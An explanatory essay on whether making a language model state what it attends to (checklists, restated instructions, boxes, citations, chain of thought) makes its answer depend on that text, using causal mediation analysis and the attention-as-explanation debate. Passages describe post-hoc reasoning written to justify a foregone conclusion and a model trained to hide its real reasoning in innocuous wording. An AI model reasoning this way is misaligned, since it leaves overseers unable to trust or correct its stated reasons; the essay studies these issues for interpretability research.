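# Does making a model state what it attends to guarantee that its output depends on it?

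## Models that state what they attend to before they answer

Many systems built on large language models make the model write down what it is attending to before it answers. For example, a customer-service agent restates the instruction that applies to the conversation, an automated grader fills in a checklist before giving a mark, and a model that works on photographs may list a box around each object before giving the count. We call any such text a *label*, and the part of the input it names, such as a sentence, an image region or a document, its *referent*. A chain of thought, the free-form reasoning a model writes before an answer, is a series of labels, one for each step.

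Developers ask a model to label what it attends to because they expect its answer to depend on those labels. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and to describe them we first need to define some terms.

### Restated instructions, rubrics and boxes

In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) describe a method they built for Parlant, their open-source framework for customer-service agents. The designer of an agent gives it guidelines of the form "when X, then Y". Before acting, the model must fill in a form with questions about those guidelines. If a guideline is to check the stock when a client asks for a drink, the model copies out the condition, explains whether the conversation meets it, copies out the action, notes whether the agent has already carried it out, and finally scores the guideline's relevance from 1 to 10. Guidelines that score 6 or more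 go to the part of the system that writes the reply, which has its own form.

The design is based on the idea that language models recall material near the end of their input better than material in the middle, so it has the model restate instructions near the end. Karov and colleagues ran 87 test scenarios five times each on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agents with the forms passed 90.2% of the time, against 86.1% with a free-form chain of thought and 81.5% with no written reasoning. The difference between the two kinds of reasoning is fewer than four scenarios in 87. Some of it may also come from the worked examples in the prompt, which showed completed forms to the agents that used forms but only final responses to the chain-of-thought agents. A higher pass rate also doesn't show whether a given reply depended on the instruction the model had just restated.

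Writing something first also doesn't always help. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning could make models follow instructions less well on prompts with simple, checkable constraints, such as a minimum word count.

Rubrics do a similar job in marking. *ChemArgus* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry problems, divides each question into separate scoring points. For prose explanations, a second model session judges each point and gives its evidence and confidence level, all of which are archived. *ChemArgus* expects this to make the rubric auditable, so that a reader can trace a published score to the points that earned it.

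With images, the label is often a set of coordinates. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, trained models to write boxes into their reasoning as plain numbers. After writing a box, the model continues from the original image and the numbers, without receiving any new pixels. Part of the training reward goes to any output with at least one well-formed box, whether or not the box surrounds anything relevant. Other systems give the model an edited image to work from. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, since retired from ChatGPT, which could crop and zoom an image while reasoning. When a user asks Google's Gemini 3 Flash to count the fingers on a hand, it can run code that draws a numbered box on each finger, and the marked image is then added to the model's input. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, writes that this scratchpad "ensures"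 that the final answer rests on "pixel-perfect understanding".

Anthropic describes quotations and citations with similarly strong verbs. In its developer guide *Reduce hallucinations*, it recommends having its model Claude copy out word-for-word quotations from a long document before starting the task, and says that this grounds the responses in the actual text. When it launched a citation feature, Anthropic (2025) described the citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses", which is a claim that those passages causally affect the responses.

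Developers generally want people to be able to inspect, edit and override the intermediate text and so steer the outcome, an expectation that Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Breaking the Chain*. Karov and colleagues add that the text helps with debugging, because when a reply goes wrong, the designer can look for the field where the reasoning failed. The hope that humans can correct the model is clearest in robotics. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model for a robot arm to write a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the positions of the objects before each action. An operator could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall"; ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit, and the arm continued from the rewritten text. The researchers report that this raised the success rate on their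 hardest tasks by 48%. They also concede that the model could state a plan and then choose an action that deviated from it.

### How a label enters the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this left-to-right or autoregressive language modelling.

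Given a prompt *x*, the model first generates a label *l* with probability *p*(*l* | *x*), and then generates an answer *y* from both the prompt and the label, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *l*). For example, when an automated grader reaches the words "Final grade", the text before it contains the question, the student's answer and the completed checklist, and the network computes the mark from all of them together. It might add up the checklist, judge the student's answer afresh, or do some of each. Any influence of the prompt on the answer that does not pass through the label is a *direct path*, and ordinary generation allows such influence.

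The word "attend" can be confusing here because it also names something inside the network. At each position in the text, the network compares the current token with itself and with every earlier token. It then scales the resulting scores and uses a function called softmax to convert them into positive weights that sum to one (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). These *attention weights* determine how much information the current position takes from each of the others, and a large model computes many separate sets of them for every token.

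A sentence such as "I am attending to the refund rule" is ordinary output, so the model can write it whatever its attention weights are. Karov and colleagues hypothesize that restating an instruction strengthens the attention between that instruction and the user's request, but they did not test this.

### A chemistry answer and its checklist

An exam question about silicon makes the rest easier to follow. It comes from RiceChem, a dataset that Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset*, assembled from a college chemistry course: 1,264 student answers to four questions, which teaching assistants marked true or false against 27 rubric items. The question gives the energy needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from a silicon atom, namely 3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kilojoules per mole. Students must explain why each removal costs more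 than the one before, and why the values are spaced as they are. (The third and fourth electrons come from the atom's outer shell, numbered *n* = 3. The fifth comes from the shell beneath, *n* = 2, where it sits closer to the nucleus and feels a stronger pull.) The rubric has eight items:

1. The answer cites the decreased repulsion between electrons.
2. It relates that decrease to decreased potential energy.
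3. The third and fourth electrons feel the same core charge, meaning the net positive charge that pulls on them.
4. The third and fourth electrons leave the *n* = 3 shell, at the same radius.
5. The fifth electron leaves the *n* = 2 shell and feels a higher core charge.
6. The fifth electron leaves the *n* = 2 shell and has a smaller radius.
7. The answer correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy.
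8. It explains that relationship only partially.

Items 7 and 8 exclude each other, so a perfect answer earns seven Trues.

Sonkar and colleagues trained models to judge one checklist item at a time. Each item is worth a set number of points, and the score is the sum of the points earned. They call the result "interpretable by design". Somov and colleagues gave the same material to general-purpose language models, but had the model fill in the whole checklist and then write the grade itself. They instructed it that the grade equals the number of items marked True. Here the label is the completed checklist, and its referents are the passages in the student's answer that satisfy, or fail to satisfy, each item. For one good answer, Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, marked the first seven items True and wrote a grade of 7. When the researchers changed item 7 to False and had the model write the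 grade again, it wrote 6.

### Dependence on the label and dependence on the referent

An output can depend on what the model says it attends to in two ways. The mark depends on the label if a different checklist would have changed it, and on the referent if it would have changed had the student not written the sentence about the *n* = 2 shell. Dependence on the referent is called *reliance*. In a causal graph, these are separate routes into the mark, and either can exist without the other.

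If a grading model's score depends on its checklist, an item it wrongly marks True will count toward the score even though nothing in the student's work supports it. In another example from Somov and colleagues, a student wrote loosely about shielding and an inner orbital, and the reference checklist marks only two items True for that answer. Qwen-3 8B marked further items True, including the higher core charge on the fifth electron, and gave the answer a 6. When the researchers replaced the model's checklist with the reference one, it gave a 2. The student's answer was the same both times, so the drop came from the checklist.

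The paper describes the model's own checklist in this example as supporting a 6, but the printed checklist contains only four Trues. This may be an error in the appendix. If it isn't, the model did not follow the checklist it wrote but then followed one that the researchers supplied.

The evidence from the robot arm is similar but weaker. In one failed trial, the task was to pick up a screwdriver, but the model's text identified a hammer as the screwdriver and the arm reached for the hammer. The wrong name may have caused the wrong reach, as Zawalski and colleagues believe. But the network could also have misread the image and made both errors as a result, without the text influencing the arm. Their trials with an operator are more informative because a person prompted the changes to the text.

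A model can also give a true label but reach its answer in some other way. For example, a grader could fill in all eight checklist items correctly and then set the mark only by the essay's length and fluency. Fan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model is asked how many zebras a photograph shows. The model first writes that there are six, then lists seven boxes, which is the correct number. The boxes cannot have informed the count, because the model wrote it before the first coordinate.

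In a milder version, the grader relies on the student's sentence about the *n* = 2 shell but reads it directly and ignores its own entry for item 6. A student who only wants a fair mark has little reason to complain, but a teacher who corrects a wrong entry will find that the mark does not change. Which dependence matters therefore depends on the label's purpose. If people are meant to correct the model through the label, the output must depend on the label, but if the label is meant to give confidence that the answer rests on evidence, the output must rely on that evidence.

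### Faithful, plausible, correct and grounded

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. Anthropic has drawn the same contrast by asking whether Claude's written reasoning shows the actual steps or is sometimes a plausible argument made up for a foregone conclusion.

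Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks broken. Even if people make better decisions with the explanations than without them, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although no highlight had anything to do with how the system reached its answer.

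They also caution that when a system's makers call it inherently interpretable, that claim still needs to be tested. This applies to the RiceChem grader too. Its score is the sum of its items, so that step is not in doubt, but it might mark item 5 True because of the student's argument or merely because the words "core charge" appear. Finally, they advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

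Correctness is a separate property. An answer is *correct* if it matches the right one, which for the silicon question is the mark that the reference checklist implies. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human-provided right answers from tests of faithfulness, because a model reaches wrong predictions through a process just as it does right ones. After the researchers changed item 7 to False, the grade of 6 agreed with the edited checklist but was incorrect, because the student had earned 7.

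Developers use *grounded* loosely, for almost any output that comes with a quotation or a box. In a stricter sense, an answer is grounded if the label is true of its referent, the answer would change if the referent changed, and that change would reach the answer through the label. For the silicon grader, this means that the student did write that the fifth electron leaves the *n* = 2 shell at a smaller radius, that the mark would fall without this passage, and that it would fall because item 6 had turned False. The edit that moved the grade from 7 to 6 is evidence about the link between checklist and mark, but not about whether the model marked items True because of the student's sentences. To find that out, someone would have to change the sentences.

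## Why stating something first does not make the answer depend on it

Developers put the label before the answer because text can only influence text that comes after it. But this order only makes it possible for the label to influence the answer. The network still has access to the whole prompt, so it may compute the same answer whatever the label is.

### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays the same. Ordinary generation allows three arrows: from the input to the label, from the label to the answer, and from the input straight to the answer (the direct path). No arrow runs from the answer to the label.

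On a given task, any of these arrows can be negligibly weak. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, changed the instruction or the written reasoning, one at a time, and sorted the results into four graphs. In a *chain*, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. With a *common cause*, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. *Full connection* has all three arrows. Under *isolation*, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

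A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fit three of these graphs, depending on the task. On sums of long numbers, it got 78.2% right after writing out its own working. Accuracy was 76.8% when researchers replaced that working with perfect working and 76.4% when they put random wrong digits in it. Neither change was statistically significant. But when they left the working alone and added a sentence to the prompt suggesting a wrong total, accuracy fell to 22.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, wrong numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading suggestion made no real difference.

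A missing arrow in this study means only that Bao and colleagues found no effect in a few hundred problems, and they caution that their categories are not strict. Even so, one model's answers seem to have depended on its reasoning in one task but not in another, so a result on one task may not hold on another. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which uses the same graphs, concludes that a language model's real behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning towards an answer and explaining one it already favors.

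### Total, direct and indirect effects

Observing a model does not show whether its output depends on the label it states first. A grader may give high marks after checklists full of Trues, but a good essay would produce both. Setting the label by hand to a value *l*, written do(*L* = *l*), helps test whether the output depends on it. As Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, this cuts every causal arrow into the label, so the input no longer determines it.

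Epidemiologists faced the same problem with exposures that cause disease both directly and through some intermediate step. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, analyzed when the two can be told apart, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl then gave definitions that also hold in nonlinear systems, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Let *Y*(*x*, *l*) be the probability of a particular answer when the input is *x* and someone has set the label to *l*. Let *L*(*x*) be the label that the model itself writes for *x*. For a change of input from B to A, the definitions are:

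- **Total effect:** *Y*(A, *L*(A)) − *Y*(B, *L*(B)). The input changes, and the label changes with it as usual.
- **Natural direct effect:** *Y*(A, *L*(B)) − *Y*(B, *L*(B)). The input changes, but the label stays as the model wrote it for B.
- **Natural indirect effect:** *Y*(B, *L*(A)) − *Y*(B, *L*(B)). The input stays at B, but the label is the one the model would have written for A.

Pearl compares the direct effect to a test from American employment law, in which a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. In a *natural* direct effect, the label takes the value it would have had anyway, while a *controlled* direct effect fixes it at some chosen value for every case.

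Natural effects are hard to measure in people. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the indirect effect, a doctor would have to withhold the drug from a patient and give them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, but nobody knows that amount without giving the patient the drug first. Robins and Greenland showed that even a trial that gives each person both treatments in random order cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. Naimi and colleagues (2014) reviewed a long technical dispute about how to interpret such "cross-world" quantities, which combine what happens under two incompatible treatments.

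Rerunning a language model with different reasoning can test whether its answer depends on what it wrote first. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) took a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a variant that asks about Neptune instead. They obtained written reasoning for each question, then swapped the reasoning. The Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning gives the indirect effect, which is how much the answer changes when only the reasoning changes. The Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning gives the direct effect, which is how much it changes when only the question changes.

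### An example with numbers

Suppose a model answers yes or no about two inputs, A and B. It always writes the label 1 for A and 0 for B, and those labels are correct. By swapping the labels, a researcher finds these probabilities of "yes":

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Input B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Without intervention, the model always produces label 1 for input A and label 0 for input B. It answers "yes" after 95% of the 1s and "no" after 95% of the 0s, so the label and answer agree 95% of the time. Changing the input from B to A raises the probability of "yes" from 0.05 to 0.95, a total effect of 0.90. Someone who saw only these results might think the label caused nearly all of that effect.

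The direct effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so if the label were held at 0, changing the input would still produce eight-ninths of the total effect. The label adds 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 when the input is A, and 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 when the input is B. Mediation, the share of the total effect that passes through the label, is therefore about 11% when measured with input A and 17% with input B.

These two figures differ because the input and the label *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The label matters less for A because A already pushes the answer strongly towards "yes". Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect plus the label's contribution measured at the other end of the change, which here is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. Measuring the direct effect with the label at 1 gives 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and adding the other figure, 0.15, also gives 0.90.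 Adding 0.80 and 0.15 overshoots the total by 0.05. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this discrepancy, the mediated interaction, which here is 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.85 + 0.05 = −0.05.

In more extreme cases, a single figure can be badly misleading. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. Likewise, a model that said "yes" only for input A with label 1 would show no direct or indirect effect when measured from input B, although its answer would depend on both the input and the label.

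A second model could answer "yes" with probability 0.95 after label 1 and 0.05 after label 0, whatever the input, so that its answers depend entirely on the label. No amount of observation in normal use would distinguish it from the model in the table, however often label and answer agree, because the two models differ only on combinations of input and label that never occur unless someone intervenes.

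### Why editing text is a clean intervention

When a researcher replaces a model's label and runs the model again, the network recomputes everything from the new text and has no separate memory of the label it wrote before. Its internal values depend only on the text and its fixed weights, and the only randomness is in the draw that picks each token. The same label after the same prompt therefore gives the same answer probabilities whether the model or a person wrote it. In symbols, *P*(*y* | *x*, do(*l*)) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *l*). Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the general point that researchers have complete control over a neural network's computation, so they can create alternative cases that clinicians can't.

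Editing the label can change its meaning, length and fit with the input all at once, and can produce text that the model would never write. If the answer then changes, the researcher knows that the edit caused it, but not which of these effects was responsible.

Some studies describe such experiments using Pearl's *front-door criterion*, which was made for a different situation. The usual example is smoking and lung cancer, where some hidden trait might cause both. If smoking causes cancer only by way of tar in the lungs, a researcher may be able to work out its effect from observations alone, without making anyone smoke. For a cause *X*, a mediator *Z* and an outcome *Y*, the criterion requires that:

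1. *Z* lies on every causal path from *X* to *Y*.
2. No open path through a common cause links *X* and *Z*.
3. *X* blocks every such path between *Z* and *Y*.

The effect of setting *X* to *x*\* is then the sum over *z* of *P*(*z* | *x*\*) times the sum over *x* of *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)*P*(*x*). *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) points out that these assumptions amount to complete mediation, with no direct effect. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, proved that the formula can still hold under some violations of the second and third conditions, but always requires the first. They consider a case where the only path from *X* to *Y* bypasses *Z*, and the formula returns the overall rate of the outcome, as if *X* had no effect.

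In ordinary generation, the direct path breaks the first condition. If inputs A and B are equally common, the formula applied to the table gives a probability of "yes" of 0.575 for A and 0.45 for B. The estimated effect is 0.125, when the true one is 0.90. (It is the average of the label's two contributions, 0.10 and 0.15, so the formula has missed the direct effect entirely.)

Somov and colleagues invoke the criterion for their checklist experiments, although they describe the model as predicting the grade from both the student's answer and the checklist. Their results don't rely on the criterion, because they choose the input themselves, so no hidden trait can cause both the input and the grade. They then set the checklist by hand while keeping the input the same, which measures the checklist's effect directly. They also say that a grade that agrees with its checklist may still come from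 a shortcut in the input.

### Three models with perfect labels

Suppose a company allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, and a support agent decides each request. Before each decision, the agent writes a label such as "The 30-day rule applies, and the purchase is 12 days old." The label is always true and the decision is always right. At least three mechanisms could produce this record without the decision depending on the label's content.

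The network can settle on "yes" early, while it processes the customer's message, and this internal decision then causes both the label and the answer. The two always agree in this case, so counting how often they agree would not reveal the problem. Changing the purchase date in the message would not reveal it either, because the label and the answer would change together, just as they would if one led to the other. Editing only the label does reveal it, because the answer is still "yes" when the label is changed to say the purchase is 40 days old. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning *post-hoc* when a model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. GPT-3.5's long sums looked much like this. Researchers can also sometimes predict an answer from a network's internal values before the model has written any reasoning.

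Deleting the label can be a misleading test if the agent has a backup route. This agent takes its answer from the label, but works it out from the customer's message when the label is missing. When a researcher removes the label, the answer stays "yes", which wrongly suggests that the agent wasn't using the label.

Philosophers call this *preemption*. In an example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, although her throw caused it. The philosopher David Lewis therefore held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives a military version as a network of neurons, in which the general's neuron makes the private's fire, but the major's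 would have done so if the general's had not fired.

Changing the general's order would reveal more than silencing the general. Similarly, changing the label to say the purchase is 40 days old should change this agent's answer to "no". Mueller recommends both kinds of test for components inside a network, switching a component off where it is active and on where it isn't. Another agent might compare the label with the customer's message and use the message whenever they conflict. Its answer would stay "yes" even after the label was edited, just as it would if the agent had decided early. The researcher would also have to remove the purchase date from the message, so that the agent couldn't fall back on it, and see whether the answer then followed the label.

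Real networks contain such backups. Mueller cites attention heads (units that each compute their own set of attention weights) that take over when researchers disable other heads. It is less clear whether large language models have the simpler kind of redundancy, where two causes act at full strength at once and either alone would be enough.

**An arbitrary code.** Suppose that every label for an eligible customer happens to begin with "The" and every label for an ineligible one with "Under", and that the network has learned to answer from that first word alone. If a researcher swaps the labels of an eligible and an ineligible customer, both answers change. The researcher would correctly conclude that the answer depends on the label, but would miss that the stated reason plays no part. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but opens with "Under" would reveal this. So would changing "12 days"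 to "40 days" while keeping the opening, as long as the researcher also had the swap result to rule out an early decision. Wang and colleagues describe a related shortcut in models that inspect images, where zooming in can shift the answer regardless of what the enlarged crop shows.

### What a guarantee would require

One way to try to make the answer depend on the label is to remove the direct path from input to answer, so that *p*(*y* | *x*, *l*) is the same for every input *x*. A *bottleneck* does this by showing only the label to the part that answers. The input can then affect the answer only through the label, but it need not affect the answer at all. A bottlenecked agent that refused every refund would satisfy the condition, whatever its labels were. The agent that reads only the first word would also behave the same with a bottleneck, and labels can leak information about the input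 that their plain meaning does not contain.

A guarantee would therefore also need evidence that changing the label's content changes the answer in the way the content implies. If the answer is meant to rest on evidence in the input, the label must depend on that evidence too.

Even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first. In another of Hall's examples, which Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

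The silicon question from RiceChem can produce the same pattern. The good answer earned 7 points, one for each item marked True. Its grade depends on item 7, which is for a full explanation of how the two energies relate, and item 7 depends on the passage that completes the student's explanation. But if the student had left that passage out, a careful grader would have marked item 7 False and item 8, which is for a partial explanation, True, so the grade would still have been 7.

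Mueller cites conditions under which, if a first variable affects a middle one and the middle one affects a last, the first also affects the last. It is enough that the middle variable lies on every path between the other two and that the first can put it into every possible state. A bottleneck guarantees only that the middle variable lies on every path. Even when both conditions hold, they ensure only that some change to the input would change the answer, not that changing a particular sentence would. Testing that requires changing the sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

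### Does faithful reasoning have to form a chain?

Many experiments check whether a model's answer depends only on its written reasoning, with no direct influence from the question, and researchers call the model unfaithful when the answer doesn't meet this condition. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer.

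Stated reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A model may solve an easy question before it writes anything, then accurately describe how it did so. Dependence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model could write that the answer is A because of B while the wording secretly encodes that the answer is A because of C. The answer would then depend on the text alone, but for reasons no reader could see. In a comment on the essay, Max Nadeau notes that Roger and colleagues trained a model to do such hidden reasoning, and that paraphrasing the text defeated every encoding they tried. Nadeau doubts that paraphrasing would still work if training pushed the model to get around it.

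nostalgebraist also doubts that anyone should want the chain. People's decisions depend on many more things than they could write down, and an explanation that leaves some out is not a lie. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, likewise argue that one common test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning.

One argument against testing faithfulness with edited text is a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... You regain control and finish the sentence with "French." Your answer is true, but the experimenter's standard counts you as unfaithful because the answer doesn't follow from the words you were made to say.

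The objection does show that the chain should not be treated as the definition of faithfulness. The support agent that decides early could be perfectly faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense if its label reported the real grounds for the decision. But a supervisor who corrected that label would not change the agent's answer. The label's accuracy would also depend entirely on the link from the hidden decision to the text, which could fail without changing the answers.

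nostalgebraist's positive case for reading the reasoning is strongest on hard problems. The network can do only so many steps in sequence for each token, so a longer calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the text. Models don't normally get the same benefit from writing a row of dots instead. The direct path still carries whatever the network can work out without writing it down, and that grows as models improve. A label is thus more likely to matter on a task that the model could not do without it, and a test on easy questions may understate how much the model uses its reasoning elsewhere.

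If the model in the Paris example answers "French" after the false text, the edit failed because the direct path was strong enough to override it. This doesn't show that the model's unedited reasoning misreported anything. Replacing a false label with a true one is a fairer test in this respect, because the answer that fits the text is then also correct.

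## Attention weights, erasure tests and citations

When an AI support agent writes that it is attending to the refund rule, an engineer could check this against the network's attention weights. If the weights on the rule were high, the statement would be literally true, but the answer might still not depend on the rule. Researchers were debating whether high weights imply dependence before language models commonly described their own attention, because many researchers treated the weights as explanations.

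### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Papers on text classifiers often included a heatmap that colored each word by its attention weight. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether these heatmaps show what produced the output. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The classifiers were mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one layer of attention on top.

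Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently show which words a model's output depended on. They ranked the words in each text by attention, then by how much the output changed when they deleted each word. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but left its output almost unchanged, and often found some. For one hostile film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01, or firmly negative, with both.

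This is probably partly because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into its internal values at every position, so a high weight on the position of "was" can also bring in information from "waste". With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with a gradient measure, which tracks how the output responds to tiny changes in each word. For film reviews, the agreement was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace also found an exception among the recurrent models. When the task was to spot diabetes in hospital notes, shifting attention did change the output for patients who had it, perhaps because a few words are enough to make the diagnosis.

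Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the substitute weights prove less than they seem to. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so even if a second set of weights gives the same prediction, the first may still describe how the model reached it.

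Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so scrambling the weights there could have little effect. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then passed the learned weights to a much simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word that the first model attended to can be useful to the second model even if the first made little use of it.

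Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. When only one removal changed it, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy partly explains the unchanged decisions, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

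Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention usually took fewer removals than removing them in random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed context into each word, ranking items by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention on more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

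The dispute continued in 2024. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argued that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect and described a way to isolate the part of attention that affects a transformer's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. The 2019 experiments tested a case that is in one way easier than a large language model reporting its own attention. Their classifiers had one or two attention layers, while a large language model has many sets of attention weights in every layer, so it isn't clear which of them a sentence like "I am attending to the refund rule" would have to match.

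### The right region and the wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images. It used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer, such as a line on a receipt. For every layer, it compared attention on image patches inside the box with attention on those outside it. Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question, while deeper layers gave more attention to the image and concentrated it on the boxed evidence.

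Across several model families, average attention in deep layers was far higher on the evidence than on the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. In one example, a model attended to the right place but gave an answer about a "nano receiver" that the image did not support. The researchers suspect that "nano receiver" often appeared next to "Logitech" in the model's training text. The statistics are averages, so they don't show what share of wrong answers came after attention to the right place.

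Attention located the evidence fairly well. Liu and colleagues measured how often a random patch inside the box received more attention than a random patch outside it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 66–80% for six models when they averaged over the deeper half of the layers. It rose to 79–85% when they used only the best tenth of the layers and cleaned up the resulting map.

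They then darkened the parts of the image that had received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models. For four of them, a different model's attention determined which parts were darkened, so those gains don't show whether the four had attended to the evidence themselves. The other four, from the Qwen and Gemma families, used their own attention maps and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. By contrast, telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed each model's accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

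A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the region. It may have misread a 7 on the receipt as a 1, in which case the answer still depended on the receipt. But the results do show that a model can give high attention to the evidence and still fail to use it well. Later layers can discard or override what earlier layers took from it. Even a true report of attention would therefore not establish that the output depended on the evidence. Establishing that requires changing the evidence, as later experiments with corrupted image crops do.

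### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With text, the simplest change is to delete something. An *erasure test* deletes the words that a label names, or deletes everything else, and measures how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two versions their standard names. Let *x* be the input and *r* the *rationale*, meaning the snippets offered as support for the output. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then:

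- **Comprehensiveness** = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*). A high score means that the model loses confidence when the rationale is missing.
- **Sufficiency** = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*). A low score means that the rationale alone keeps the model nearly as confident as before.

A rationale consisting of the whole input would do well on both measures, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly. When a method scores every word instead of selecting a snippet, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

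Attention did poorly by this measure. On a task of checking claims against source texts, deleting the words with the highest attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037, hardly more than deleting random words (0.034). LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, scored 0.212, though it has an advantage because this process is much like the test itself. On film reviews, attention matched the passages that people had highlighted better than LIME did, which made it more plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but it was less faithful, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against LIME's 0.187.

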